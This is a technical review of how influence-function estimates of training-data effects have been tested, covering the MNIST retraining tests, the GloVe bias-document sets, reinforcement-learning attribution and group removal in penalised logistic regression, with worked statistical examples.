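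The correlation was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.90 by Fisher's approximation, if the pairs are independent and roughly normal. At that correlation, the typical error is still about half the standard deviation of the measured changes, even after the best possible rescaling. The model broke most of the formula's assumptions, so the theory didn't guarantee a result this good. The result became the main evidence that influence estimates work for neural networks, and Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, described it as one of the few cases where they do.

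### Choosing points by the size of their estimates

In all of these tests, Koh and Liang removed the images with the largest estimates. That is a sensible way to use a limited number of retrainings, but it raises r. Suppose that the 55,000 estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that each measured change is the estimate plus an unrelated error with standard deviation 2. Then r would be about 0.45 in a random sample and 0.83 among the 500 largest estimates.

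Most of that 0.83 comes from distinguishing helpful images from harmful ones. The selected estimates are all above 2.6 or below −2.6, so the plot has two separate groups of points. Within the helpful group alone, r would be only 0.14. These numbers do not reconstruct the MNIST tests, where the errors may have been much smaller.

However, *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, which discusses the same practice in neuroscience, points out that sampling extreme cases inflates a real correlation but doesn't create one where none exists. Koh and Liang's estimates must therefore contain real information about the effects of removing points. If the errors are unrelated to the estimates, choosing points by their estimates doesn't bias the slope of the best-fitting line or the mean absolute error, so those two numbers would have been easier to compare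 with other tests than the correlation.

To test the selection directly, Basu and colleagues trained a similar small network on a tenth of MNIST, with a penalty on large parameters. They retrained it after removing images from two groups, the 100 images with the highest estimates and 100 images around the 30th percentile. The correlations were high in the first group and much lower in the second. They concluded that only the estimates for the most influential images are accurate.

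The result does not establish that. If about 5,500 estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, then 100 neighbouring ones at the 30th percentile have a standard deviation of only 0.015. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give an r of 0.995 in a random sample but only 0.15 in that group. Psychologists call this range restriction. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* gives the example of college students, whose intelligence may correlate only weakly with later success because it varies so little. Basu and colleagues themselves note that the estimates in their second group varied less. Comparing the mean absolute errors in the two groups would have answered their question better.

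Testing only large estimates also misses images whose estimates are wrongly small. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows this for linear regression, where the estimate ignores leverage and can therefore miss the most influential point. A point with an estimate of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1 has a true effect of 1.11, while a point with an estimate of 0.8 and a leverage of 0.5 has a true effect of 1.6. A tester who can retrain only once and picks the point with the larger estimate will find that the estimate is close to the true effect, but will miss the more influential point.

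### One test image, and a warm start

Koh and Liang's plots show results for one misclassified test image per model, though they say the pattern held more broadly. A misclassified image makes effects easier to measure. In two-class logistic regression, the gradient of the query loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. An image with p = 0.2 therefore has effects 80 times as large as the same image would have with p = 0.99. This makes little difference to r if retraining is exact, since predicted and measured effects grow together. In a network, where retraining adds noise, larger effects are easier to distinguish from the noise, so r goes up.

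Basu and colleagues found that the choice of test image strongly affected the correlation for some models. For the small network, r was 0.95 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.92 for one with a median loss. For LeNet, an older and somewhat larger network with 44,000 parameters, r was 0.83 and 0.28. Even among high-loss images, the small network's Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. One image is too few to test the estimates, although the small network's results support Koh and Liang's remark about a broader pattern.

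Where retraining starts matters only for the convolutional network, because the other two models have a single minimum. Retraining a network from scratch can lead to a different solution, and the difference between two solutions may be far larger than the effect of one image. A warm start keeps the network near the solution at which the estimate was computed, so it removes noise and tends to raise r. But the test then measures how the existing network would change if training continued without the image, instead of what a network that had never seen the image would be like. If the network hasn't converged, part of each measured change comes from the extra training.

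Basu and colleagues compared the two procedures and found that they gave similar parameters and correlations. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, doubt that this holds for larger models and datasets, where nobody had shown the procedures to be equivalent.

### What a random sample would have tested

A random sample of 500 images from the 55,000 would contain only four or five of the 500 with the largest estimates. Nearly all the dots would be close to zero, and r would mostly depend on whether the estimates put small effects in the right order. That order matters to someone who wants to pay each data owner according to the value of their data, or to rank a whole dataset. Koh and Liang's choice is better for someone who only wants to inspect the few most influential images, because it tests whether large estimates correspond to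 large effects.

For logistic regression, a random sample is practical because retraining with an accurate optimiser can detect very small changes in the loss. For a network, retraining noise could hide most of the effects, so the tester would need to repeat each removal with many random seeds. With only one run per image, a low r could mean either that the estimates are poor or that the measurements are too noisy. A mixed design, with some images from the top of the ranking and others drawn at random, would answer both questions if the tester reported the two groups separately.

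### The right order on the wrong scale

With a small enough dataset, researchers can test every point instead of choosing a few. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, removed each point in turn from an artificial dataset with three clusters and measured the effect on every other point. They compared ordinary estimates, for a network trained and tested with the same loss, with "cross-loss" estimates, for a network that learned the clusters without labels and was then tested with a classification loss. The cross-loss formula takes the query gradient from the test loss, and the Hessian and the training gradient from the training loss.

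For one of the three classes, every correlation was above 0.8 with both kinds of estimate. For the other two, 38% and 36% of the correlations were above 0.8 with the ordinary estimates, and 52% and 44% with the cross-loss estimates. According to the appendix, the ordinary estimates were often orders of magnitude away from the measured effects, and the cross-loss estimates were less prone to this. The paper's formulas omit the factor 1/n, which might account for part of the gap between estimated and measured effects, but not for the difference between the two kinds of estimate, since both omit it.

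These are leave-one-out effects, so interactions between removed points can't be the cause. Because r ignores scale, estimates on the wrong scale can still correlate well with the effects and identify the most influential points, but they can't be used to tell whether removing one of those points would raise the loss by 0.1 or by 0.001.

Estimates can have a high rank correlation with measured changes even when they differ from them by more than scale. Epifano and colleagues plotted estimated and measured changes for two small networks, one trained on measurements of iris flowers and the other on MNIST. The Spearman correlation was about 0.85 for both networks, although the two sets of values agreed closely apart from their scale for the iris network and differed markedly for the MNIST network.

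## Sets of documents: word embeddings retrained without them

Removing a set of documents can measurably change a model even when removing any one of them has no detectable effect. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) used sets for this reason in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers and pick up stereotypes from their training text. Brunet and colleagues wanted to know which documents a stereotype came from, so their query was a bias score instead of a loss.

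### The bias score and the estimate

The score comes from the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares two sets of target words, such as science words and arts words, by how close they are to male and female words. A target word's association is its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words. The score is the mean association of the science words minus that of the arts words, divided by the standard deviation over all the target words. For example, if two science words have associations of 0.3 and 0.1 and two arts words have −0.1 and −0.3, the means differ by 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.26 and the score is 1.55. The score lies between −2 and 2. Brunet and colleagues used a second score, which compares musical instruments and weapons by how close they are to pleasant and unpleasant words.

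They trained the embeddings with GloVe, which first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together. Let Xᵢⱼ be the count for words i and j. GloVe then chooses a word vector wᵢ, a context vector uⱼ and two offsets to minimise

Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ·uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²,

where the weight f rises with the count and stays at 1 once the count reaches 100. The counts for a corpus are the sums of the counts for its documents, so removing a document means subtracting its counts.

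GloVe has 6.8 million parameters on the smaller of the two corpora and 86 million on the larger, so the full Hessian would be far too big to use. Brunet and colleagues treated the context vectors and offsets as constants. Each word vector then has its own small Hessian Hᵢ, with 75 or 200 rows, and the estimated new vector is

wᵢ − Hᵢ⁻¹ (gradient with the new counts − gradient with the old counts).

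Only the words in the association test affect the score, so the method computes new vectors for just those words and calculates the score from them. Estimating the effect of each of 29,344 Wikipedia articles took about two hours on a desktop workstation. Fewer than a dozen embeddings could have been retrained in the same time.

The estimate is likely to understate how far a word vector moves. With the context vectors fixed, the loss is quadratic in wᵢ, so the same formula gives the exact new vector if the Hessian is recomputed after the removal. Removing documents lowers the counts, which can lower the weights but never raise them, so the recomputed Hessian is no larger than the old one in any direction. The estimate therefore divides by too much, as it does for the sample mean. It also omits the movement of the context vectors during retraining.

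### One article against the noise

Two GloVe embeddings trained on the same text have different bias scores because of retraining noise. The science and arts score averaged 1.14 over ten embeddings trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

The largest value in the supplement's list of the most influential articles for this score is −0.52, for "Hormone Therapy Study Finds Risk for Some". The minus sign means the article lowers the bias. If the value is a percentage of the average score, as in the paper's histograms, removing the article changes the score by 0.006, about a twentieth of the standard deviation between runs. Measuring this change with a standard error half its size would require training about 3,500 embeddings with the article and another 3,500 without it.

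The effect of a typical article is much smaller, so Brunet and colleagues did not test single documents. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) likewise states that, in general, the effect of removing one training point is so noisy that a stable measurement may take an extremely large number of runs.

### Removing documents together

If the effects of single documents have a variance of 1 and retraining noise has a variance of 100, the measured changes have a variance of 101. Even a perfect estimate of the effects would then have a correlation of only √(1/101) ≈ 0.10 with the measured changes.

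If we remove k documents at random and retrain once, the variance of the set's effect is k, provided the documents' effects add up and vary independently. The noise variance is still 100 because we retrain only once. A perfect estimate therefore has r = √(k/(k + 100)).

| What the tester removes and measures | Variance of the effects | Variance of the noise | r of a perfect estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
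| Single documents | 1 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Sets of 100, removed together | 100 | 100 | 0.71 |
| Sets of 1,000, removed together | 1,000 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Sets of 100, removed one document at a time and the results added | 100 | 10,000 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the tester adds up 100 separately measured leave-one-out effects. The sum includes the noise from each measurement, so r is no better than for single documents, although each set requires 100 retrainings instead of one. The sum also misses any interaction between the documents, as it did for the duplicate points in least squares.

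The correlations in the table follow from a formula for the effect of measurement error, which Vary and colleagues credit to Spearman (1904). If the noise variance is λ times the variance of the true effects and the tester averages R retrainings per removal, the noise divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R). Removing 100 documents together therefore raises the correlation as much as retraining 100 times without each document. But it gives less information about the estimates for individual documents, because errors in opposite directions within a set cancel.

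The ratio of 100 in the example is modest. Vary and colleagues retrained a network that classifies small images on random halves of its 50,000 training images. For a typical query, the noise variance was 3.43 times the variance of the true effects. If the images' effects add up independently, the variance of the true effects is 12,500 times as large for random halves as for single images. The ratio for single images would therefore be about 43,000, and even a perfect estimate would have an r of only 0.005.

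*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) warns that the signal is too weak if the sets are too small. Very large sets, however, increase the errors from extrapolation and interactions.

Removing random sets of documents reduces the effect of retraining noise on r, but not the effect of errors in the estimates. If the estimates and errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, as in the MNIST illustration, r is 0.45 for single documents even without retraining noise. For random sets of 100, the summed estimates have a standard deviation of 10 and the summed errors have one of 20, so r is still 0.45. As random sets get larger, r approaches the value it would have for single documents without retraining noise, but doesn't exceed it.

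### The sets and the results

For each corpus, Brunet and colleagues trained ten baseline embeddings and averaged the estimates over several of them. They ranked the documents by their estimated effect on each score. From each Wikipedia ranking, they formed sets of the top 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 articles for raising the bias, and sets of the same sizes for lowering it. The *New York Times* sets ranged from 100 to 10,000 articles. This gave ten targeted sets for each combination of corpus and score, or 40 in all.

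For comparison, they also drew 36 random sets, six of each size for Wikipedia and six of 10,000 articles for the *New York Times*, where training took much longer. They trained five new embeddings without each set, changing only the random seed.

They estimated each set's effect by subtracting all of its counts at once, because the gradient is not linear in the counts. Adding up the estimates for individual documents gave nearly the same result.

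| Corpus | Target words compared | Average baseline score | Standard deviation between runs | r² for the ten targeted sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | Science, arts | 0.957 | 0.150 | 0.986 |
| Wikipedia | Instruments, weapons | 0.108 | 0.213 | 0.993 |
| *New York Times* | Science, arts | 1.14 | 0.124 | 0.995 |
| *New York Times* | Instruments, weapons | 1.32 | 0.056 | 0.997 |

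The lowest r² corresponds to an r of 0.993. The estimates ranked the sets correctly, but they understated the change when removing a set reversed the bias.

Removing a targeted set gave a score significantly different from the baseline in 38 of 40 cases, and both exceptions were sets of ten Wikipedia articles. Removing a random set did so in only 2 of 36 cases, about as many as a 5% threshold would produce by chance if random removal had no effect. The smaller corpus alone therefore does not explain how removing the targeted sets changed the bias.

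The supplement gives correlations only for the targeted sets. A correlation among the random sets would have been hard to interpret, because their effects were too small to distinguish from the noise with five retrainings per set. Even perfect estimates could have correlated only weakly with the measured effects.

Brunet and colleagues also compared their estimates with a simpler way of choosing Wikipedia articles, based on word counts. They removed sets of the same size chosen by each method and measured the change in the science and arts score as a percentage of the baseline.

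| Aim and number of articles removed | Chosen by word counts | Chosen by influence estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the bias, 10 | −4% | −40% |
| Lower the bias, 30 | −23% | −57% |
| Lower the bias, 100 | −50% | −147% |
| Lower the bias, 300 | −67% | −187% |
| Raise the bias, 10 | −0.5% | +32% |
| Raise the bias, 30 | +20% | +53% |
| Raise the bias, 100 | +15% | +79% |
| Raise the bias, 300 | +47% | +84% |

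A change of −187% takes the score from 0.96 to about −0.83, so removing 1% of the articles was enough to reverse the bias. Each row compares sets of the same size, and in all eight rows the articles chosen using the influence estimates had a larger joint effect. This comparison gives better evidence than the correlations do that the estimates identify influential articles.

### How size and sorting raise r

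A high correlation across sets of different sizes may show only that larger sets have larger effects. Suppose that removing a document raises the loss by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 between documents. Giving every document the same estimate doesn't rank the documents at all. But across random sets of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 documents, with equally many sets of each size, the summed estimates would have an r of 0.91 with the true effects.

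Sorting the documents by estimate before dividing them into sets can raise r even when all the sets are the same size. The same estimates had an r of 0.45 for random sets of 100. If the sorted list is instead cut into consecutive sets of 100, the errors within a set still partly cancel, and their sum still has a standard deviation of 20. The estimates no longer cancel, because each set contains documents with similar estimates. Their sums have a standard deviation of about 100, so r rises to 0.98, although the estimate for each document is unchanged.

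The targeted sets in the GloVe test differed in size and were also sorted. To see how much this could matter, suppose 29,344 estimates follow a normal distribution, with the same errors of 2 and no retraining noise. Taking the top 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 documents in each direction gives an r² of about 0.999. Even if the correlation for single documents were only 0.13, r² would be about 0.986, which matches the lowest value in the GloVe test.

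The test shows that the single-document estimates contained some information, because otherwise the targeted sets would have behaved like random ones. The correlations for the targeted sets can't show how good the estimates were, and this calculation is consistent with very good estimates.

McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, took the agreement on sets as strong evidence that the estimates could be trusted, and applied them to individual documents. The method multiplies each document's word counts by its estimated effect on the bias and subtracts the result from the corpus's counts, so that biased documents count for less. Averaged over ten trials, the science and arts score fell from 0.577 to 0.461, and the instruments and weapons score from 1.04 to 0.964. These averages don't test the individual estimates either, because each score combines adjustments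 for many documents, and errors in those adjustments can cancel.

### Overlapping and separate sets

The targeted sets also overlapped, since the top 30 articles include the top 10, the top 100 include both, and so on. If the estimate for the top article is wrong, the error affects all five sets in that direction. If the errors for individual articles are independent and of equal size, the summed errors of the top 10 and the top 30 have a correlation of √(10/30) = 0.58. The ten dots on each plot are therefore not independent checks, so Fisher's interval for r would be too narrow.

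If the sets do not overlap, an error in one document's estimate affects only one dot. In the GloVe test, sets made of the articles ranked 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and so on would have avoided the overlap and the unequal sizes, but not the sorting. Random sets that do not overlap would have avoided all three, but they would have needed many more retrainings because their effects were so small.

Overlap between sets also makes a test more sensitive to a single very bad estimate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* warns that one badly scaled value can spoil a test based on summed estimates. That value enters about half of the sums when each set is a random half of the data, but only one when the sets don't overlap.

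Keeping the sets separate limits how many there can be. The Wikipedia corpus yields only 29 separate sets of 1,000 articles. *GUDA* (2026), which estimates the influence of whole groups of images, divides a dataset into ten classes of 5,000 images each, so each query has only ten dots. With ten dots and an observed r of 0.80, Fisher's 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95.

A tester who draws overlapping random sets can plot as many dots as the available compute allows. If the tester draws each set independently, the overlap does not bias r for that dataset. The extra dots make r more precise, but they don't show whether the estimates would work on other documents, because they reuse the same ones.

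### Sets of 4,096 records in reinforcement learning

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used sets for the same reason as Brunet and colleagues. In online reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, trains on records of what happened, and collects new records with its updated behaviour. Removing one record usually has a negligible effect on the agent's final behaviour, and chance events in the environment make each retraining come out differently. Removing a record can also change which records the agent collects later, so the retraining has to include collecting new data.

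For two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, Liu and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 4,096 records from two rounds of training. For each set, they retrained 32 times without it and averaged the change in validation loss. They repeated the test with three seeds. Each round produces 4,096 records, so if they drew from both rounds together, each set was half of the data and two sets shared about 2,048 records on average.

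| Estimate | Ant, Pearson | Ant, Spearman | HalfCheetah, Pearson | HalfCheetah, Spearman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL-IF, including the effect on later data | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, without that effect | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| TracIn, which compares gradients without using curvature | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Random values | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

The Spearman scores are a form of the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between summed estimates and retrained outputs. They are far below the GloVe correlations, but this does not show that the estimates are far worse, because the sets here were random and all the same size, so neither sorting nor differences in size raised the correlation. In the earlier calculation with 29,344 documents, estimates with a correlation of 0.19 for single documents would reach an r² of about 0.993 on the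 sorted sets.

Retraining noise may also have lowered the scores, but it would have to be very large to explain them by itself. A perfect estimate would have an r of 0.19 only if the noise left after averaging 32 runs had about 27 times the variance of the sets' true effects. Interactions between records are another possible cause, because each set was so large.

Liu and colleagues did test single records in FrozenLake, a much simpler game on a small grid, using 256 retrainings to measure the effects. The Pearson correlation was 0.69 for the full RL-IF estimate, 0.54 for TracIn, and 0.46 for RL-IF without the effect on later data. The last two have standard errors of about 0.16, so the test doesn't clearly show that including later data helps. It does show that testing single removals can be practical when the environment is simple and retraining takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds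 of times.

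## Large groups of similar points: high correlation with wrong magnitudes

Retraining noise disappears if the model has only one solution. Koh and colleagues therefore tested groups on logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, where one retraining per group gives the exact set-removal effect. They removed up to a quarter of the training data and chose groups of similar points to make the estimates as inaccurate as they could.

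### Seventeen hundred groups per dataset

| Dataset | Task | Training points | Features | Penalty per point, λ/n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | Predict whether a patient returns to hospital | 20,000 | 127 | 0.00022 |
| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 | 0.001 |
| Dogfish | Distinguish photographs of dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.022 |
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 0.001 |
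| CDR | Decide whether a text says that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 0.0001 |

For each dataset, Koh and colleagues picked 100 group sizes, evenly spaced from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. At each size they built one group in each of five ways:

- points with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
- points from one cluster in the features
- points from one cluster in the gradients
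- random points from one class
- random points from the whole dataset

Koh and colleagues chose another 1,200 groups using six test points, three picked at random and three with the highest loss. For each test point, they drew 100 groups from the training points with large positive influence estimates and 100 from those with large negative ones. This brought the total to 1,700 groups of seven kinds, or slightly fewer for MNIST, where no digit accounts for a quarter of the images.

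They measured the effect of each removal on a test point's score (the weighted sum of its features, before conversion to a probability), on the test point's loss, and on the loss of the removed points themselves. The Spearman correlations between the estimates and the measured effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The estimates nearly always had the right sign but were usually too small, and both the absolute and relative errors could be large.

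The mix of groups helped raise the correlation. The largest groups had 100 times as many points as the smallest, most groups came from the extremes of some ranking, and only 100 of the 1,700 were random samples of the whole dataset. Koh and colleagues drew some of the small groups from a wide pool of points so that small groups would not always have the highest average estimates. Differences in size could still raise the correlation, as they could for the sets of documents.

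### Groups that arise naturally

Koh and colleagues also tested groups they had not designed. The labels in CDR come from 28 labelling functions, which are small rules that either label a text or abstain. If several rules labelled the same text, the training set contained one copy for each rule, with the weight divided among the copies. Removing a rule therefore removed only its own copies.

The Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing each rule was 1. This ranking was fairly easy to get right. Each rule gives only positive or only negative labels, so removing it helps one class of test examples and hurts the other, and rules that labelled more texts had larger effects. Surprisingly, the accuracy of a rule's labels did not predict its influence.

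The other natural groups came from MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Each group contained the examples written by one of 380 crowdworkers. The Spearman correlation was lower for these groups, between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the genre of the test text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence, so group size cannot explain this correlation, though it may explain the one for the rules. This case is also closer to the problem of paying contributors by their influence.

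### The Newton step

To find out where the errors came from, Koh and colleagues compared the influence estimate with a more accurate one. It is easier here to work with the sum of the training losses than with their average. Let T be the Hessian of that sum, including the penalty, let g be the sum of the removed points' gradients, and let R be the part of T that the removed points contribute. Then

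influence estimate of the parameter change = T⁻¹g,

Newton step = (T − R)⁻¹g.

At the trained parameters, the gradients of all the points and the penalty add up to zero, so removing points whose gradients sum to g leaves a gradient of −g. The remaining curvature is T − R, where T is the curvature of the full dataset and R is that of the removed points. If the remaining loss were exactly quadratic, its minimum would be (T − R)⁻¹g away, and the Newton step would land on it. The influence estimate starts from the same gradient but divides by T instead of T − R.

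For example, a logistic regression might have one weight, no penalty and 100 training points, all at x = 1. Sixty have label 1 and forty have label 0, so the fitted weight is ln(60/40) = 0.405. Retraining without 25 of the points with label 1 gives a weight of ln(35/40) = −0.134, a change of −0.539. Each removed point has a gradient of −0.4 and a second derivative of 0.24, so g = −10, T = 24 and R = 6. The influence estimate is −10/24 = −0.417, and the Newton step is −10/18 = −0.556.

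| Quantity | Influence estimate | Newton step | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in the weight | −0.417 | −0.556 | −0.539 |
| Change in loss, query at x = 5 with label 1 | +0.24 | +1.01 | +0.96 |
| Change in loss, query at x = 5 with label 0 | −1.84 | −1.76 | −1.74 |

The error of the influence estimate splits into two parts:

true effect − estimate = (true effect − Newton effect) + (Newton effect − estimate).

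For the weight, this is 0.539 − 0.417 = (0.539 − 0.556) + (0.556 − 0.417), ignoring the minus signs. The Newton step is off by 0.017, and the influence estimate differs from the Newton step by 0.139.

The Newton step misses the true effect only because the curvature changes as the parameters move. In least squares it doesn't change, so the Newton step is exact. For other losses, Koh and colleagues bound the Newton error by a quantity proportional to

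n k² / (σ_min + λ)³,

where k is the number of removed points and σ_min is the smallest curvature of the summed loss before the penalty λ is added. The constant depends on the size of the gradients, on how quickly the Hessian can change, and on how sensitive the query is to the parameters.

The Newton step was very close to retraining on most of the datasets, with somewhat larger errors on Diabetes. (Koh and colleagues left out MNIST because the computation would have taken too long.) So most of the error in the influence estimates came from their difference from the Newton step. That difference comes from using an outdated Hessian and, when the query is a loss, from ignoring the curvature of that loss.

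The Newton step has two drawbacks. It needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, and its values are not additive, so a set's score can't be found by summing the scores of its points.

### Why harmful groups were an exception

The estimates reliably understated a group's effect on a test point's loss when removing the group raised that loss, but not when removing it lowered the loss (a negative influence).

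The estimate ignores the upward curvature of the query loss, which adds a positive amount to every effect. If the effect is positive, the estimate is too small because the parameters move further and the loss rises faster than predicted. If the effect is negative, these two errors have opposite signs. In the table, the estimate for the query with label 1 is a quarter of the true effect, while the estimate for the query with label 0 is slightly too large in magnitude.

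Adding a group instead of removing it reverses the direction of the error. Adding 25 points with label 1 to the same dataset changes the weight by 0.348, but the influence estimate is 0.417 because the old Hessian lacks the curvature that the new points add. Koh and colleagues expect influence estimates to overstate the effects of additions for this reason.

### Copies of one point, and the role of the penalty

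If all the removed points are copies of one point x, and the query is a score, the Newton effect is a multiple of the influence estimate:

Newton effect = influence estimate / (1 − kh), where h = c xᵀT⁻¹x

and c is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the point's score. For logistic regression c = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This has the same form as the factor for identical points in least squares, with h as a generalised leverage. In the one-weight example kh = 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, and 0.417/0.75 gives the Newton step of 0.556.

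Koh and colleagues show that this factor always lies between 1 and 1 + σ_max/λ, where σ_max is the largest curvature that the data contribute in any direction. The factor reaches its upper limit when the copies supply all of the data's curvature in their direction and that curvature is σ_max. Removing them then reduces the curvature there from σ_max + λ to λ, because the penalty doesn't depend on the data. On a plot of Newton effects against estimates, all the dots therefore lie between a line of slope 1 and a line of slope 1 + σ_max/λ.

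With a penalty ten times as large as σ_max, the factor can only vary from 1 to 1.1, so the estimates are nearly right and nearly proportional to the effects. With a penalty a thousandth as large as σ_max, the limit is 1,001, and the wedge hardly rules anything out. There is a similar limit for *any* group if the outcome is the loss on the removed points themselves. Apart from third-order terms, the factor is then at most

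1 + 3σ_max/(2λ) + σ_max²/(2λ²).

Koh and colleagues varied the penalty on four datasets, using a tenth of MNIST to save time. A larger penalty reduced the errors and generally raised the correlation, as the theory predicts. The penalties in the main tests, chosen by cross-validation, were small compared with σ_max, so the theory allowed the dots to fall anywhere in a wide wedge. But the dots for the loss on the removed points followed a narrow curve within it.

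### Opposite signs and two separate lines

When an arbitrary group is removed, the estimated and true effects on a test point's score are not confined to a wedge and can have opposite signs. Least squares gives a simple example because the Newton step is exact there. Suppose we remove two points whose cross term is zero, so that their exact effects add up. Their estimated effects on a prediction are +0.3 and −0.5, and their leverages are 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing each estimate by one minus the point's leverage gives true effects of +3.0 and −0.56. The estimates sum to −0.2, but removing both points changes the prediction by +2.44.

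Koh and colleagues constructed a failure of this kind for logistic regression. They drew 120 points from two overlapping clouds in 60 dimensions, one cloud per class, and used a tiny penalty. For every pair of points, they measured the angle between the estimated parameter change and the Newton step, and they kept the 120 pairs with the largest angles. They then solved for a test point on which the estimates and the Newton effects would be almost uncorrelated. For some of these pairs, the two had opposite signs.

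They chose both the pairs and the test point to make the estimates fail, so the result doesn't show how often such failures occur. They also compared the estimates with the Newton step, not with retraining. Still, the result shows that summed estimates can have the wrong sign and don't always understate the effect.

Their other counterexample consists of several copies of each of four points in a plane, two on each axis with opposite labels. Every group contains copies of only one point, so the wedge applies and every estimate has the right sign. But the points on one axis are further from the origin, so the factor 1/(1 − kh) grows much faster on that axis as copies are removed. The dots on the plot therefore form two lines with different slopes, and the overall correlation can be low.

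Suppose that five groups have estimates of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and actual effects 1.05 times as large, while five others have estimates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and actual effects 12 times as large. The second five all have smaller estimates but larger effects than the first five. The Spearman correlation over the ten groups is −0.52, even though every estimate is too small and has the right sign, and the estimates rank each set of five perfectly.

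The correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 were measured on these datasets and groups with penalised logistic regression. They may not hold elsewhere, because the theory permits much lower values for a penalty this small. Koh and colleagues left open why the correlations are so high on real data and whether they would be as high for neural networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins later proposed near-equal leverages as the reason. These would explain why groups of similar size share a common factor, but a new dataset may not have them.

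### Rescaling each point

The rescaled estimates of Rubinstein and Hopkins extend from least squares to other losses as a sum of Newton steps, one for removing each point on its own:

rescaled estimate of the parameter change = Σ (T − Rᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ, summed over the removed points,

where gᵢ is the gradient of point i and Rᵢ is its contribution to the Hessian. For logistic regression, this again divides each ordinary estimate by 1 − hᵢ, now with the generalised leverage hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀT⁻¹xᵢ. No further inverse is needed.

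Their retraining tests used both random and structured groups from Enron, Dogfish, two pairs of classes from a set of small photographs, and a collection of sound recordings. The rescaled estimates agreed closely with the full Newton step. On Dogfish, the ordinary estimates matched the rescaled ones only when the penalty was strong.

These tests suit the method because Dogfish has more features than training points, so single points can have high leverage, and because the groups contained at most 5% of the data, which limits interactions between points. As with the sample mean, rescaling barely changes the estimate for a large group of points with low leverage. In the one-weight example, it changes the estimate from −0.417 to −0.421, still far from −0.539.

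A mislabelled training point is a better application. Rubinstein and Hopkins took test images of cars and trucks, gave each a wrong label and added it to the training set. They estimated how much removing it would change the model's score for the same image. The ordinary estimates mostly understated the change, and the rescaled ones were much closer. Since only one point is removed, there are no interactions between removed points to miss. Someone using ordinary estimates to search for planted examples could overlook one because its leverage is high.

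Their theorem gives a limit on how far the rescaled estimate can be from the Newton effect. The limit grows with k², and for logistic regression it applies only when

k ≤ (1 − h_max)/(2δ),

where h_max is the largest leverage and δ is the largest overlap between two different points, on a scale where a point's overlap with its own duplicate equals its leverage. For duplicates with a leverage of 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The guarantee then doesn't cover even one removal.

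### Adding the interactions between pairs

The pair term in the interaction-aware estimate of Heo and colleagues corrects a different part of the error. With d = T⁻¹g as the ordinary estimate of the parameter change, the term is

½ dᵀH_f d,

where H_f is the Hessian of the query loss. For logistic regression, the contribution of two training points a and b to the added term is proportional to

(p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) x_aᵀMx_b,

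where y is the label, coded as 0 or 1, p is the predicted probability of label 1, and M = T⁻¹H_f T⁻¹. If two points have similar features, x_aᵀMx_b is normally positive. The sign then depends on the labels, because p − y is negative for label 1 and positive for label 0. Two similar points with the same label get a positive interaction, so removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of their estimates. Two similar points with different labels get a negative one.

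For the query at x = 5 with label 1, the added term raises the estimate from 0.24 to 0.47, against a true effect of 0.96. The term can't close the gap because d is too small. Koh and colleagues had suggested a more direct remedy, computing the query loss at the estimated parameters, which gives 0.60. For the query with label 0, the added term changes the estimate from −1.84 to −1.62, slightly further from the true −1.74, because the two errors had almost cancelled and the term corrects only one of them.

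In their retraining tests, Heo and colleagues built each group from a random training point and the points whose model outputs were most similar to its own. They used 50 groups for each combination of dataset and model, with 400 points per group, or 100 for one small dataset. All groups in a test were the same size, so group size could not raise the correlation as it could in the 2019 study, and it cannot explain the improvement of up to 0.67 from the pair term.

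Two other methods that score examples separately, TracIn and TRAK, did about as well as the ordinary estimates when Heo and colleagues summed their scores. An older correction by Basu, You and Feizi, which refines the estimated parameter change but keeps a linear approximation of the query loss, gave unstable results. Combining it with the interaction term either made little difference or made the correlation much worse. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a neural network's retrained parameters need not change smoothly as examples lose weight.

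They report only rank correlations for these tests, so the results do not show whether the interaction term also brings the sizes of the estimates closer to the true values.

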